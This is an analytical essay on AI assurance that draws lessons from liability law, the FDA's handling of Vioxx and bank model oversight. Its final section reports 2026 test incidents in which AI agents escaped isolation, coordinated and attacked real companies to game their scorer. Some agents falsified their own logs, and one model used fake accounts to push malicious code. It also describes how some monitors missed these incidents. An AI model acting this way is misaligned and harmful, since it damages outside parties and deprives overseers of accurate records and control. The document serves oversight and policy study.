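If a test had shown that 95% of the people SyRI flagged had committed fraud, that would have strengthened the case that the system was useful. It would not have answered the objection, because an accuracy test does not measure the intrusion on everyone whose data the state combined, including the many people who were never flagged and never knew about it.

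Assurance could have helped with part of the problem. If the state had published the model's design and let an independent body check it, the court would have had less reason to call the system unverifiable. But someone would still have had to decide whether the aim justified the intrusion, and a government that wants to catch fraud is poorly suited to judge that about its own system. The argument for courts as outside judges is convincing for this kind of question.

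Court review can take years. The SyRI legislation had been in force since 2014, so the state could use the system for years before a court stopped it. Mobley filed his case in 2023, and no court has yet ruled on whether Workday's software discriminates.

### Rules in advance and liability afterwards

The economist Steven Shavell compared regulation with liability in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Regulation sets requirements before anyone is hurt, while liability makes a company pay afterwards, which gives it a reason to be careful beforehand. Which works better depends on the circumstances.

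Companies usually know more than regulators about their own risks and the cost of reducing them. This favours liability, because a company that expects to pay for harm will look for the cheapest way to prevent it, whereas a regulator may demand too much from one company and too little from another. Liability also tends to be cheaper to run, since courts deal only with cases where something has gone wrong, while regulators have to deal with every company.

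The other two factors favour regulation. A company may be unable to pay for all the harm it causes, so the threat of a larger judgment has no further effect. It may also escape being sued. Suppose a vendor could spend $1 million to remove a fault that would otherwise cause $5 million of harm. If every victim would sue and win, the vendor would save money by fixing it. If only one victim in ten would, the vendor expects to pay $500,000, so leaving the fault in place is cheaper.

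Rejected job applicants rarely know how the software ranked applicants, so they will probably not sue. Shavell's analysis therefore supports some regulation of hiring tools, even though large vendors could afford to pay damages. It supports less detailed regulation where the risks differ a lot between employers, as they do when each one configures the software for itself.

Minimum standards and liability can each fill gaps left by the other. A minimum standard reaches companies that expect to avoid lawsuits or could not pay damages. Liability gives companies with unusually high risks a reason to do more than the minimum. In a second paper that year, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell showed that a regulator can set a lower standard when liability also applies than when regulation is used alone. This works only if companies that meet the standard can still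 be held liable, because otherwise they would have no financial reason to exceed it.

Shavell was writing mainly about accidents, where it makes sense to compare the cost of a precaution with the cost of the harm. That comparison does not fit SyRI well, because the court was deciding whether the state had the right to use the system. Compensating everyone whose data it used would not have given the state that right.

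### What a passed evaluation should count for

A court could ignore a passed evaluation, treat it as one piece of evidence that the company was careful, or let it block the claim. American law on medical devices includes both the first and the last of these approaches.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a patient sued the manufacturer after a pacemaker wire with 510(k) clearance failed. The manufacturer argued that federal law ruled out the patient's state-law claims because it prevents states from imposing safety requirements on medical devices that differ from or add to the federal ones. The Supreme Court disagreed because the FDA had found the wire equivalent to an earlier product but had not determined that its design was safe.

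*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst during a heart procedure. The catheter had gone through premarket approval, the FDA's full review for the riskiest devices. This time the court held that federal law did bar the patient's claims about its design and labelling, because the FDA had examined that particular device and required the company to make it as approved. By the court's figures, a full review took the agency about 1,200 hours on average, compared with 20 for a 510(k) application. Patients can still sue if the company broke the FDA's requirements and state law provides a matching claim.

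The reasoning in *Riegel* is respectable. The FDA weighs a device's risks against its benefits for all patients, whereas a jury sees one injured person and none of the people the device helped. Different juries could also demand incompatible designs. It seems fair that a company gets more protection after 1,200 hours of FDA review than after 20. Nearly all AI devices have taken the shorter 510(k) route, so most of their makers do not get this protection.

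But an approval reflects what the reviewers knew at the time. If a fault emerges three years later, *Riegel* can still block a claim about the approved design, so patients depend on the FDA to notice the fault and act. Barring claims also removes a source of evidence that the regulator may need, because lawsuits force companies to hand over internal documents. A complete bar is hard to justify for software whose performance changes with its users and their data. A passed evaluation deserves weight in court if an independent tester tested the same claim that the court has to decide, for the version and conditions in dispute. A good impact ratio for race would then carry some weight in a case about race but none in Mobley's age claim.

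The European Union's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly covers software, including AI, and lets people claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data. A claimant must normally prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. But if the claimant shows that the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court must presume that it was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

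Under the directive, a product that breaches safety requirements is presumed defective, but a company that met them all can still lose. A court takes the requirements into account when it decides whether a product was defective, and the company has a full defence only if following legal requirements caused the defect. This fits Shavell's reasoning about compliance, but the directive is stricter than his analysis on breaches. He thought a breach should not automatically lead to liability, because some companies break a rule without creating much danger. Allowing companies to rebut the presumption partly addresses this concern.

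The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states have until the same date to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. People generally cannot rely on a directive itself against a private company, so in a country that misses the deadline, an injured patient would have to use the existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. National laws can also differ on whether a company escapes liability when nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

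The presumption will be weaker for AI at first, because the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, claimants cannot rely on a breach of those requirements, though other safety laws, such as those on medical devices, already apply. In any case, a rejected job applicant would have to use discrimination law, because discrimination alone does not count as damage under the directive.

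### Evidence for courts and the incentive to keep less of it

Courts depend on evidence produced within the assurance process, even if they judge from outside it. In Mobley's case, according to Bot Mutiny, Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data obtained from the parties did not contain it. A log could show whether the software scored a particular applicant. If such logs are missing or incomplete, the judge may have to decide 15,000 claims without a full record of whom the software scored.

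A court can use test results, version histories and monitoring data while still applying its own standard and reaching its own decision. It can use a tester's numbers, for example, without accepting the tester's definition of fairness. This is the best reply to the view that law should stay out of the assurance process.

The possibility of a lawsuit also gives companies a reason to measure and publish less. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum penalty for breaking Local Law 144 at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Suppose an employer's lawyers think that publishing an impact ratio of 0.7 would raise its chance of losing a $10 million discrimination case by ten percentage points. Publishing would then cost the employer $1 million on average, nearly twice the maximum penalty, so the employer would be better off hiding the audit or never commissioning one. The real gap is larger, because Gerchick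 and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they wrote their paper.

*Null Compliance* found signs of this behaviour but could not prove it. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two areas, but the employer may simply have stopped using the tool. The paper notes that no federal body has offered employers a safe harbour, which would prevent the results they publish from being used against them.

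A safe harbour would probably produce more audits, but it could prevent an applicant from using the evidence that shows discrimination. A narrower version might protect a company for a limited time after it finds and reports a problem, provided it fixes the problem and preserves the data. People harmed before the fix could still sue.

The other option is to put companies at a legal disadvantage when records are missing. Under the Product Liability Directive, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. A company that kept good logs can use them in its defense. This reverses the incentive in New York, but it works only if the law also specifies what companies must record. Otherwise, a company could truthfully say it has nothing to disclose. Gerchick and colleagues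 recommend that employers file every audit with the enforcement agency, in a standard format and with the tool's version number, and leave old audits online. Several employers had replaced last year's audit with the new one at the same web address.

Better records raise the same problem as the SyRI case, because checks for discrimination need sensitive data about applicants. Many applicants will, with good reason, not want a prospective employer to have that information. An independent auditor could hold it separately, use it only to check for discrimination and delete it after a fixed period. Applicants could also be free to withhold it, but refusals would limit how much the audit, or a court, could learn.

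## Drug safety after Vioxx and whether the approver should also monitor

Courts are independent, but they usually rule years after the harm. A regulator can act sooner, and one that approved the product already knows a lot about it, but it may also be slow to admit that the approval was a mistake. Americans argued openly about this tradeoff after the drug company Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in September 2004.

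### How the risk emerged

The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999 for arthritis and short-term pain. The drug appealed mainly because it seemed to cause fewer stomach ulcers than older painkillers such as ibuprofen. Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the FDA office that approved it, told a Senate committee in *Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D* (2004) that about 5,000 patients had taken the drug before approval, with no sign of extra heart attacks or strokes. But David Graham, a scientist in the agency's Office of Drug Safety, told the same committee in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004* that patients on a low dose in an early Merck trial had nearly seven times the usual risk of a heart attack.

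After the approval, Merck compared a high dose of Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller, in an 8,000-patient trial called VIGOR. The results, published in November 2000, showed that heart attacks were about five times as common with Vioxx. VIGOR had no placebo group, because a placebo would have left people with rheumatoid arthritis in pain. The trial therefore could not show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation. In 2002, one large study of patients in ordinary care linked high doses of Vioxx to twice the risk, and another found no protective effect from naproxen.

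In April 2002, the FDA changed the Vioxx label to describe the VIGOR results and advise against long-term use of the high dose, but did not put the heart risk under "Warnings". According to Graham, doctors went on prescribing the high dose as often as before. The new label also cited a placebo-controlled trial in Alzheimer's patients that had found no extra risk after 14 months. In September 2004, another placebo-controlled trial, in people prone to colon polyps, showed more heart attacks and strokes among patients taking Vioxx from the eighteenth month onwards, and Merck withdrew the drug. The Alzheimer's results may therefore have looked reassuring partly because they stopped too early.

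By then Graham had spent nearly three years on a study with Kaiser Permanente, a large American health plan. KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says* reports that the study covered 1.39 million patients, of whom 26,748 had taken Vioxx and 40,405 a competitor, Celebrex. Compared with Celebrex, high doses of Vioxx raised the risk of heart attack and sudden cardiac death 3.7 times, and low doses 1.5 times. In his study report, Graham estimated that Vioxx had caused nearly 28,000 extra cases in the United States. Using the risks from Merck's own trials instead, he estimated 88,000 to 139,000. Kweder pointed out that such studies have to allow for smoking, diabetes and other causes of heart disease, and that their results had conflicted.

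### The approving office and the safety office

In the FDA's drug centre, the Office of New Drugs approved drugs and decided what to do if problems appeared later. The Office of Drug Safety, since renamed the Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology, studied reports of harm but had no power to act on them. If its staff thought a drug was dangerous, they had to persuade the colleagues who had approved it, and they could not count on an answer. Pink Sheet's *FDA Drug Safety Office Needs Better System To Track Recommendations* reports that an internal review singled out follow-up on the office's recommendations as something to improve.

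In August 2004, Graham wanted to tell a conference that nobody should take high doses of Vioxx. He testified that managers pressed him to change this conclusion, and that the director of the Office of New Drugs justified this by saying the FDA was "not contemplating" such a warning. Kweder said that colleagues raised scientific questions and Graham revised the conclusion voluntarily. Graham also said that a manager in his own office called the study "a scientific rumor" on 22 September. Merck withdrew the drug eight days later.

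It is hard to judge from the testimony who was right about the motives. But even if everyone acted in good faith, some of the people reviewing Graham's conclusions worked in the office whose decision he was questioning, and that office would also decide whether to act on his findings.

### The case for a separate safety body

Graham mainly argued that an office that has declared a drug safe will resist evidence that it isn't. His example was Rezulin, a diabetes drug that caused liver failure. It left the British market in December 1997 but stayed on sale in the United States until March 2000.

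The approving office was also under pressure to work fast. Since 1992, drug companies had paid the FDA fees in return for a promise of quicker reviews, such as finishing 90% of priority reviews within six months. *A Culture of Safety* (2007), a chapter of a report by the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, says these fees paid for about half of the drug centre's work. Managers had to report to Congress on whether they met the speed targets, and the chapter suggests that safety monitoring, which had no comparable targets, may therefore have got lower priority. It is less clear that faster reviews increased the number of dangerous drugs approved, because companies withdrew only 15 drugs between 1985 and 2000, too few to show a trend.

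Graham also objected to the standard of proof. The approving office usually wants 95% confidence before it accepts a finding. That standard protects patients before approval, when the company has to show that its drug works. After approval it can put them at risk, because the drug stays on sale until somebody proves harm to the same standard.

Suppose 5 in every 1,000 patients would normally have a heart attack in a year, and a drug raises this to 7.5. A one-year trial with 1,000 people on the drug and 1,000 on a placebo would detect the difference at the 95% level only about one time in ten. To detect it four times out of five, researchers would need nearly 16,000 people in each group. If a million people took the drug, it would cause 2,500 extra heart attacks a year.

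Graham compared the FDA to someone who calls a pistol unloaded until 95 of its 100 chambers hold bullets. This overstated his point, because a result at the 95% confidence level does not mean a 95% probability that the drug is harmful. But he was right that someone has to decide what happens while the evidence is incomplete, and an approver will tend to leave its own decision in place.

A separate office is not enough by itself. Graham called the managers of the safety office the second-greatest obstacle to dealing with dangerous drugs, because they saw their job as pleasing the Office of New Drugs. Critics of the FDA therefore proposed an independent safety centre. By Graham's account, a panel had already recommended a separate safety operation with full regulatory power in the late 1970s. Pharmaceutical Processing World's *'Independent' Drug Safety Office Seen As Goal of Senate Vioxx Investigation*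 (2004) reports that even Kweder thought an independent centre was worth a careful look.

### The case for keeping the work together

The main objection to a separate safety agency is that nobody can judge whether a drug's risk is acceptable without considering its benefit. A painkiller might, compared with the alternatives, prevent eight serious stomach bleeds a year per 1,000 patients but cause three heart attacks. It may be a good choice for someone with a history of ulcers but a bad one for someone with heart disease. An agency responsible only for harm would have little reason to weigh the eight prevented bleeds against the three heart attacks.

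Such an agency would also get the blame for every harm it missed, while few people would notice if it removed a useful drug. The Institute of Medicine reports that some critics see a similar bias at the FDA, which they say leans towards caution because congressional investigations concentrate on unsafe drugs it approved and not on good drugs it turned down.

If one agency approved drugs and another monitored them, the expertise would also be divided. *The Science of Safety* (Institute of Medicine, 2007), another chapter of the same report, explains that monitoring starts from the side effects suspected at approval. The reviewers who worked through the trials know which results looked odd and which patients the trials left out, and the monitoring agency would have to learn this from their files.

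### Joint authority and the 2007 law

After the withdrawal, the FDA asked the Institute of Medicine to examine the whole drug safety system. The institute's committee visited the FDA's drug centre twice, and committee members and staff spoke confidentially with more than 30 FDA employees. They found that the approval staff and the safety staff were polarised. The committee's report, *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007, first released in September 2006), argues that regulators should reassess a drug's risks and benefits for as long as people take it.

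The committee recommended a middle course in which a member of the safety office would join the review team for every new drug, and the two offices would have joint authority over safety decisions after approval. It thought a separate centre might become necessary if these reforms fell short, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Drug Safety Reforms Not Enough To Fix Problems, IoM Committee Says*.

Joint authority answers most of the objections to a separate agency, because the people who know a drug's benefits stay involved. But how well it works depends heavily on what happens when the offices disagree. If both must agree before the FDA restricts a drug, the Office of New Drugs could still have blocked action on Vioxx. If either can act alone, the safety office could remove a drug without convincing anyone that the harm outweighs the benefit. A better rule would let either office send the dispute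 to someone who had no part in the approval and who must decide by a deadline.

The FDA had already announced a plan like this in November 2004. Panels of staff and outside experts with no direct part in a disputed decision would have 30 days to review it and advise the head of the drug centre. But in 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found the roles of the two offices unclear and recommended making the process for resolving disputes more independent, according to its report *Drug Safety* (2009).

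In September 2007, Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which gave the FDA more power over drugs already on sale but did not create a separate safety centre. The agency could now require companies to run new studies, order safety changes to labels and impose special conditions on risky drugs. It must consult both its approving office and its safety office on those conditions, but the law leaves the decision to the agency. Congress also told the FDA to build a system that searches health records for signs of harm, with data on 100 million patients by 2012. The Act also authorised more money for drug safety, according to HHS, the department that includes the FDA.

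The Act would have removed some of the obstacles in the Vioxx case. The FDA could have ordered a label change without Merck's agreement, and a search of existing records might have taken much less than three years. But the FDA was slow to give its safety office more authority. Managed Healthcare Executive reported plans to give the office's staff a clear role in approving drugs and requesting later studies. According to Pink Sheet, the FDA blamed the delay on a lack of money, but the GAO did not accept this and said the agency needed a deadline.

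### Independent challenge inside banks

American bank regulators let one organisation keep testing and monitoring together, provided that independent people check the work. Under the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), validation included checking whether a model's design made sense, monitoring whether it still worked as conditions changed, and comparing its predictions with what happened. A reviewer who doubted the credit model's 5% risk band could therefore look at the original assumptions, the latest applications and the actual defaults.

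The 2011 guidance relied on effective challenge, meaning critical review by independent experts, which is also in the current version. It said that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Graham was competent, but his office had too little influence to change the decision.

In April 2026 the regulators replaced this guidance with a looser version:

| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
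| Who checks a model | Generally staff who did not build it, do not use it and have no stake in the result | Experts independent enough to stay objective |
| What makes the check good | Critical review by objective, knowledgeable people, and action on what they find | A rigorous and effective review, more than how the bank organises its risk staff |
| How often | At least once a year | It depends on the model, how often it changes and the available data |
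| Which banks | All those the Federal Reserve supervises, in proportion to size and complexity | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |

The Federal Reserve is right that a separate department can produce a superficial review, as the FDA's critics found. But it is harder to verify that reviewers are objective than to check whom they report to. An examiner can see immediately that a reviewer works for the head of lending, but may need months to discover that the reviewer avoids awkward questions.

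The 2026 guidance applies to conventional AI models but excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks must still manage the risks of these tools under their general duties. Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reports that examiners from two of the agencies now discuss AI in every routine examination, so far mostly to gather facts. Harker argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have tools to check that these systems operate safely.

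On 4 November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly filled the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework titled with the US government's new name for AI. It covers ordinary uses such as credit decisions and customer service. The OCC (2026) tells examiners to give more weight to the consequences of a failure than to the sophistication of the technology. A simple agent that can move money may need tighter control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The framework's sixteen components include monitoring, testing and independent challenge.

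It sets no binding requirements, however. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that banks may adjust how independent their checks are based on how fast a system changes and how much it relies on models that outside companies continuously update. This is realistic, since a full outside review of every update would be impossible. But banks understand fast-changing models from outside companies least, so using one seems a poor reason to accept a less independent check.

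A bank's managers have a reason to listen to a reviewer who finds that a model mispredicts defaults, because such errors cost the bank money. Wrongly rejecting applicants costs it much less, so the outside examiner matters more for catching that kind of error.

### An accident investigator for AI

In 2017 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman looked to transport for a model, proposing a National Algorithms Safety Board named after the NTSB, the American accident investigator. He has also argued for independent experts to review plans for important algorithms in advance, monitor the algorithms in use and analyse their failures. A single board that did all three would have the same problem as the FDA, because it might have to investigate the failure of a system whose plans it had reviewed. The NTSB avoids this problem by not approving anything, and Britain's new vehicle inspectors will do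 the same.

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents in other kinds of transport, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. A similar board for AI could investigate a robotaxi crash or an agent that deletes a hospital's records. It could also compare failures across companies, which no provider can do alone.

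The board's independence does not guarantee that anyone follows its advice. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB (2026) issued 50 safety recommendations after its investigation. The transport department must answer recommendations addressed to it within 90 days, but it can refuse them. In March 2026 members of Congress were working on a bill to make the responsible agencies act. That summer the NTSB complained that Congress had left for its August recess without voting on a final version.

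An accident board would also have missed the harm from Vioxx. If a drug makes heart attacks 1.5 times as common, two-thirds of the heart attacks among its users would have happened anyway, and no investigation of a single patient could show which ones. As with the medical device that overstates its patients' risk, investigators wouldn't be called because nobody sees an accident. Finding such harms requires records of many patients, like those Kaiser held.

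### Products that change and evidence the provider holds

The comparison with drugs fails in two ways. First, a drug stays the same, while a provider may update an AI system every few weeks. A Vioxx tablet in 2004 contained the same substance as one in 1999, so researchers could combine five years of evidence about it. In the heart attack example, researchers needed nearly 16,000 people in each group for a year. If the product changed every three months, they would need more than 60,000 people in each group to learn as much about one version before the next replaced it. They could combine data from different versions only by assuming that the updates did not affect the harm they were looking for.

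Drug regulators can also separate approval from monitoring more easily, because they approve a drug for a given use once and then monitor it. With AI, evaluators have to reconsider whether the old evidence still applies after each significant update, which is an argument for keeping approval and monitoring expertise close together.

One advantage of frequent updates is that a provider can often correct software while keeping it in use. Merck could not repair Vioxx, so the FDA had to choose between a warning, a restriction and removing a drug that helped many patients. An approver may find it easier to admit a mistake when the provider can fix the product with an update.

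The second difference is who holds the evidence. Kaiser knew who had taken Vioxx and who later had a heart attack, so Graham could study the drug without records from Merck, which sold it. With AI, the provider often holds the logs of what people asked the system and how it answered. A hospital or bank may know the outcomes but not which version of the software produced a given score. A new safety agency would learn little if it had to ask the provider for both the logs and the version information.

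### Independent judgement on shared data

Separate judgement is different from separate data, though arguments about independence often conflate them. The approving and safety offices at the FDA both had the VIGOR results for almost four years, and separating their files would have made matters worse. The safety staff needed the power to reach their own conclusion and require a response to it. California's vehicle regulator had that power over Cruise, but for about the first ten days it lacked the crucial part of the video.

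The provider of a high-risk AI system could keep one record of versions, test results, complaints and incidents, which the approver and the monitor could both access directly. The approver would explain the original decision and the benefits of keeping the system in use. Someone who had not taken part in that decision would then judge whether to restrict the system. R-BED applies a similar rule inside a company when a possible harm is severe or irreversible. A regulator can protect personal data and trade secrets by limiting who sees the record, without giving its monitors a worse version of it.

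A shared record can also leave out important evidence, because whoever designs it decides what goes into it. If the provider never logs which users gave up and went elsewhere, an independent monitor will not find them even by reading every log. The monitor therefore needs the power and the budget to collect new evidence. The FDA did this to a modest extent when it partly funded the Kaiser study, which examined Vioxx's risk using patient records that Merck did not control.

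## The 2026 incidents during tests of frontier AI models

In 2026, tests of frontier AI models harmed people and companies that had no part in the tests and did not know about them. Drug trials, by comparison, can harm their volunteers but rarely harm anyone else. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models, which can write, program and carry out long tasks by themselves as agents. Companies build high-risk applications on general-purpose models, so a fault in one model can affect both a hospital's triage assistant and a bank's loan agent.

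### Agents that went beyond their tests

In early July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI can attack software. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI models independently. About 700 of these agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

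Some agents also falsified the record of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Monitors, regulators and courts rely on logs to establish what a system did, so even small falsifications are a serious problem for assurance.

Three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts to review, and left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report. METR admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its decisions about editing and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. Britain's vehicle inspectors, by contrast, will have legal powers to investigate without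 an invitation.

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, and deleted some of the company's records. An internal research model stopped its attack when it realised its environment was real.

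Anthropic found that the models had dismissed signs that they were on the real internet and had recklessly pursued their tasks. It found no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide evidence. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Government testers had a similar failure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, to match the tools a real attacker would have. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a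 real developer to approve malicious code. Using an independent tester therefore does not remove the risk that a model will act outside a test, and the tester's own runs need monitoring too.

### Why monitoring has to start before release

The company that built the credit model could test it on 50,000 old loans without affecting any borrower, but an agent can act while the test is running. In Anthropic's four incidents, each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds before release. If monitoring had started only at release, nobody would have monitored these runs. Monitoring therefore has to start as soon as an agent can affect anything outside the test.

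Searching the logs afterwards is a poor substitute for catching incidents as they happen. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, from January, which it discovered only in August. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The later search was thorough, but by then the affected companies had been exposed for months.

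Anthropic also checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Monitors that read the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. AISI now watches its evaluations as they run, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after the incident and resumed most of its evaluations around the end of September.

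One could object that these were laboratory accidents, which call for better containment and have little to do with approving products. Chemical companies, for example, follow one set of rules for their laboratories and another for the products they sell. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented its incidents. The objection is a good reason to have containment specialists, who need not be the people who decide whether to release a model.

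But the incidents were also relevant to the models' risks after release. Anthropic says its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe, partly because it had never tested models on an exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted solution. It has since added such a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next model, Claude Mythos 5.1, cites the incidents in raising the rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Evidence from monitoring a test therefore changed a later risk assessment, though Anthropic still released the model.

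### Incident reports, investigations and a lawsuit

The EU's duties for providers of general-purpose models are already in force, unlike its postponed rules for high-risk systems. Providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that it had received such a report from OpenAI. The report concerned a different event, in which OpenAI's agents had used several public websites, including a dormant German-language wiki, as a message board. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the law required the report, because nobody died, no critical infrastructure stopped working, and filling an unused wiki with messages was unlikely to count as serious harm to property. The Commission has not said when it received the report or which provision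 the report came under.

OpenAI may have had good reasons to report anyway. It had just admitted that it needed to disclose more about misaligned behaviour, so a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad. Reuters had also reported that OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki for weeks before saying anything publicly. But a regulator cannot rely on companies to report incidents out of embarrassment. A threshold based on harm excludes incidents like the wiki, which caused little damage but gave a useful early warning that agents could leave their intended environment and coordinate.

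*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed. It also asked about reports that new models are getting harder to monitor. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

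The companies may have a defence. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) notes that some lawyers argue such tests fall under a research exemption. Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. This exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, which these incidents were not. The lawyers' reading is therefore plausible, although it would oddly give a company duties under the Act if it planned a real-world test but none if its test escaped by accident. The exemption would be harder to use for a model that was already on sale.

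California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026) reports the state's claim that inadequate safeguards made the attack on Hugging Face foreseeable. The claim concerns how OpenAI ran its tests, so it appears not to depend on whether the models had been released. If the state wins, the threat of liability will give companies a reason to contain their experiments even where product law does not apply.

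### What the EU code and SB 53 require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how providers can meet the AI Act's requirements. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI signed in 2025. The code's safety chapter covers models with systemic risk, meaning models that could cause large-scale harm. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, binds developers of frontier models, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

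| | EU code of practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Write a safety framework, evaluate systemic risks, decide whether they are acceptable, and send the AI Office a report on the model | Publish a safety framework and, by the time of release, a report that summarises the assessment of catastrophic risks |
| While only the developer uses the model | Evaluate it at chosen points during development | Address the risks of internal use in the framework, and regularly send the state summaries of the assessments |
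| After release | Monitor the model, update the report, and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the type | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |

Both sets of rules therefore start to apply before release. SB 53 requires developers to consider that a model might get around their oversight during internal use. According to its published governance framework, OpenAI applies its processes under both laws to its released models and, in some cases, to internal models where this risk arises.

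The duty to report incidents is narrower. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or a catastrophe. The July attack might have fallen under one exception, which requires a developer to report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring. This exception applies only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI designed its July tests to measure hacking ability, and some of the agents falsified their records. It is debatable whether this increased the risk of a catastrophe enough for the exception to apply.

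The EU code partly makes up for the high threshold because, as Hennis points out, it also covers near misses, which the AI Act never mentions. If near misses suggest that a model's risks are no longer acceptable, the provider must reassess its whole safety framework. Near misses can also be grounds for updating the report on the model. The wiki would fit this category well. The code lists monitoring public forums as one way to find problems, though Hennis does not know whether OpenAI was doing so.

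The code divides responsibility for risk within a company into four roles, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses. Risk owners, such as the head of research, manage a model's risks day to day. Support and monitoring staff check how the owners manage those risks, and the executive in charge of these staff must not also run the research or product work that creates the risks. An assurance function, such as internal audit, tells the board whether the whole arrangement is adequate, and the board or one of its committees oversees it. The company must give all four roles enough staff, money, information and computing power.

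This resembles the effective challenge that American regulators expect of banks, but employees of the same company can fill all four roles. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups and several researchers and politicians object that the most demanding EU duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims.

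### OpenAI's reviews between stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (use by the company's staff) and external deployment. A model has to pass one review before it moves from research to internal deployment and another before external deployment.

The Japanese article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes OpenAI's safeguards in three stages. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in an isolated environment without live internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system stops the job automatically. Staff can also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. In the second stage, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and closely monitors how it behaves when staff use it. After release, OpenAI shifts its focus to misuse and misalignment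 among large numbers of users.

Treating staff use as a deployment is an improvement. An agent with access to a company's code and computers can do a lot of damage before any customer sees it, and a few months of staff use produce evidence that a benchmark cannot. However, programmers at an AI company use a model very differently from nurses, so good results from staff use are weak evidence of how well the model would work as a triage assistant.

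The 35 seconds also matter less than they seem to. In July, the agents exchanged messages for more than two days before the attack on Hugging Face began. If someone had noticed and understood the messages, even a stop that took an hour would have prevented the attack.

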